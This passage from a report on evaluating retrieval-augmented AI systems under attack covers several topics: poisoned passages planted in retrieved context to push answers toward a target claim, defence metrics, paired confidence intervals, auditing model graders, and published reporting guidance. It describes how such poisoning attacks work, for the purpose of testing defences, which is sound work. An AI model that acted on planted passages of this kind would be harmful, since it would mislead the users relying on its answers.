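- **Change on clean questions** is the target-positive rate with the defence minus the rate without it. Here it is +12 points, with an interval from 5 to 21.

Under this scoring rule, the defence produces no net reduction in successful attacks, but a developer who reported only the prevented cases could say that it stops a third of them (20 of 60).

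Attack success rates with and without the defence already give the net reduction, because they include the introduced cases. Splitting the net reduction into prevented and introduced cases helps testers see which answers to read. In this example, reading them showed that most of the introduced cases only mentioned the target.

Some answers would have changed by chance even without a defence. The Princeton researchers run each task five times to measure this variation. Even running the undefended condition twice would show how many "prevented" and "introduced" cases to expect by chance.

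The exact tie also depends on the setup. When Dahal and Xiong changed how the search program represents passages, TrustRAG prevented 21 cases in each of two versions and introduced 10 in one and 12 in the other, for net reductions of 11 and 9 points.

Dahal and Xiong also calculate a combined measure, the amount by which the defence shrinks the gap between attacked and clean answers:

(60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12 points.

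The apparent improvement here comes entirely from additional target-positive answers to clean questions. The combined measure is the sum of the net reduction and the change on clean questions, so a defence can raise it by making answers to clean questions worse. A report should therefore give the two parts separately.

Testers should also count how many correct answers a defence loses, because the target-positive rate can miss this. On clean Natural Questions, the KeywordAgg defence raised that rate by only 1 point. But in a separate set of 200 clean questions, the grader marked 92 undefended answers correct, and with KeywordAgg, 56 of these stayed correct and 17 became wrong. These counts are rough because the grader was less reliable on correctness than on endorsement.

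Another check is to remove the planted text and rerun the questions, which shows whether the text caused an error. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, 46 undefended answers that were not target-positive with clean context became target-positive with one false passage. When they reran the questions without the passage, 45 of the 46 were no longer target-positive.

### Accuracy, attack success and the worst attack

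Suppose a system answers 200 questions twice, first with clean context and then under attack.

| | Correct under attack | Not correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with clean context | 94 | 66 |
| Not correct with clean context | 6 | 34 |

Clean accuracy is 160/200, or 80%, and accuracy under attack is 100/200, or 50%, so the drop is 30 points. If attack success means that a correct answer stops being correct, the rate is 66/160, or 41%. If it means that a correct answer changes to the target, the rate is 40/160, or 25%. The report should give all of these figures with their definitions, because systems can rank differently on each.

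The interval for the drop should use the fact that both conditions contain the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that change from correct to not correct, c the number that change the other way, and n the total. Then

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 66, c = 6 and n = 200, the standard error is 3.7 points and the 95% margin is about ±7 points. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples would give ±9.

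This formula assumes that the questions are independent. Dahal and Xiong's questions share false passages in groups of ten, so they resample whole groups at random, recalculate the result each time and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This is better than assuming independence, but each dataset has only ten groups, so the intervals may still be too narrow. In AI 800-3 (February 2026), NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that account for differences between questions, and tests them on results from 22 leading AI models.

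Testers also need to report results for each type of attack separately. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the system abstain when there is an unusual gap between the search scores of the retrieved passages. With one false passage on HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of 60 target-positive answers. With five, it stopped none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were false and none stood out. Pooling the two gives 59 of 156, or 38%, which is far from the rate in either case.

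A report for a high-stakes use should give the worst result as much prominence as the average, because an attacker can choose the attack. But if testers try 20 attacks on a few questions each, one will probably look especially damaging by chance. They should repeat that attack on new questions and report how many attacks they tried.

### A record that others can check

The report should give string-match and grader scores for the same answers. The grader can judge whether an answer endorses a claim, and anyone can repeat the string match later and get the same result. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting web pages cited in AI answers, similarly recommends keeping one measure that needs no model grader. A large gap between the two scores shows readers which answers to check.

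A report should give the grader's exact version, settings and full prompt, because readers can't interpret its scores without them. Tests with *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a software library for checking graders, showed that minor formatting changes and paraphrases can affect graders' verdicts. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions that users of model graders should answer. These cover the version and prompt, as well as the date of access, how the testers calculated the final score, and whether there is an open alternative to a company's grader.

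An open alternative matters because a company may withdraw its model. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations call this a significant operational problem. The Alliance had used a model grader to test whether AI systems steer home buyers by race. Its manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

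For each condition, the report should include a table comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a random sample, covering every label, including abstention. Applying the same error rates to every condition can mislead, as in Fiedler's reversed model comparison. In Dahal and Xiong's audit, the grader agreed with people about abstention in 67 of the 71 cases with a definite verdict, but in only 67 of 99 when "uncertain" verdicts counted as disagreements.

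Norman and colleagues recommend validating a grader on at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels, and testing its consistency and biases together. These checks help testers choose a grader, but they can't replace an audit of the answers in the test itself.

Finally, testers should release the full answers and retrieved passages, with the string labels, grader labels and human labels in separate files. Others can then apply a new scoring rule without running the system again. Full logs can also make a faulty test usable, as they did with Dahal and Xiong's cut-off answers. If the answers contain patient records or confidential legal documents, testers could give access to an independent auditor instead.

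### What published guidance asks for

Medical reporting guidance covers much of this record, but not the attack. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. The checklist includes the tested model's version and settings, the agreement between human assessors, and the characteristics of any models that labelled data. It also includes how well a metric correlates with human evaluation "where applicable", but a correlation doesn't show whether a grader passes dangerous answers or fails safe ones.

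No TRIPOD-LLM item mentions adversarial testing or names model graders. The item closest to addressing misleading context is about how users should handle poor-quality or missing input, and it applies only to some kinds of study.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Six journals published it simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting in health research. Under one CHART item, researchers state where readers can find the data, code and model parameters. A study can complete the checklist and still lack something on it. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, from one such study, lists the study protocol as "N/A".

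In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton University comment, it focuses on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. It recommends looking at results for individual questions as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging practices. A more general draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments.

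The most specific official advice on automated grading is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and keep the grader's logs. But it excludes adversarial testing from its scope and doesn't call for a separate sample from each condition. It also suggests keyword matching to find refusals, and calls for human validation only when a model does the searching. Bhowmik's audit of refusal phrases suggests that keyword lists need human validation too.

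The Network cites one set of formal requirements, in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which evaluations must be reproducible and valid both within the test and beyond it. These principles support separate audits and saved answers, but the code applies to companies that develop general-purpose models, not to a clinic testing a system built on one.

The table sets the reporting scheme against the two documents with the most detail on scoring.

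| Item in the report | Error it prevents | TRIPOD-LLM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, with harm graded by experts | A dangerous system looks as good as a cautious one | Asks for types of error, but not these outcomes | Suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment |
| Clean and poisoned context, defence off and on | Errors caused by the defence go unnoticed | No item | Adversarial testing is out of scope |
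| Paired intervals | A chance difference looks real | Asks for discussion of statistical uncertainty | Asks for intervals or standard errors |
| Results for each attack | A good average hides a total failure | No item | No specific advice |
| Grader's version and prompt | Nobody can repeat the scoring | Covered in part by the items on labelling and prompts | Asks for logs and scoring settings |
| Human audit of each condition | Changes in the grader's errors look like changes in the system | Correlation with human evaluation, where applicable | One representative sample |
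| Saved answers | Nobody can correct the scoring later | Asks whether data and code are available | Asks evaluators to keep full logs |

Researchers often omit even the information listed in the guidance. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 kidney medicine studies and found that many left out details of their prompts and few shared code. Of the 157 health studies in the review, 41 used a model grader, but only 15 of those reported any measure to control its biases.

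### Costs, and a first test for a small team

The number of conditions multiplies quickly. A test with 200 questions, three attacks and one defence needs eight answers per question, or 1,600 in total. If two experts each mark 50 answers per condition and take three minutes per answer, they need a total of 40 hours. Li and colleagues call expert time slow and expensive in their review of medical graders, and it is likely to cost more here than running the models.

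The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. For a small team, one reasonable order is:

1. Ask an expert which wrong answers would do the most harm, and build the questions and false passages around them.
2. Run a handful of questions to check that the software saves complete answers.
3. Run 100 questions with clean context and with one realistic attack, in the form in which people will use the system.
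4. Have an expert mark all 200 answers without knowing the condition, and ask a second expert to check the dangerous ones and a random sample of the rest.

This test needs no model grader, so it has no grader errors to correct. If the system will always run with its defence on, the two defended conditions are enough to measure its robustness. The team needs the two undefended conditions only if it wants to claim that the defence helps.

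A model grader becomes useful when there are more answers than the experts can mark. The first 200 answers can then be the calibration sample if the new answers come from similar questions and the same attack. The team should tune the grading prompt on other answers, because a grader tuned on the calibration sample would look more accurate than it is.

Testing 100 questions is enough to detect a serious weakness, since a drop of 30 points would have a margin of about ±10, but it isn't enough to show that a system is safe. If experts find no seriously harmful answers among 100 given under attack, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 answers, none of them seriously harmful.
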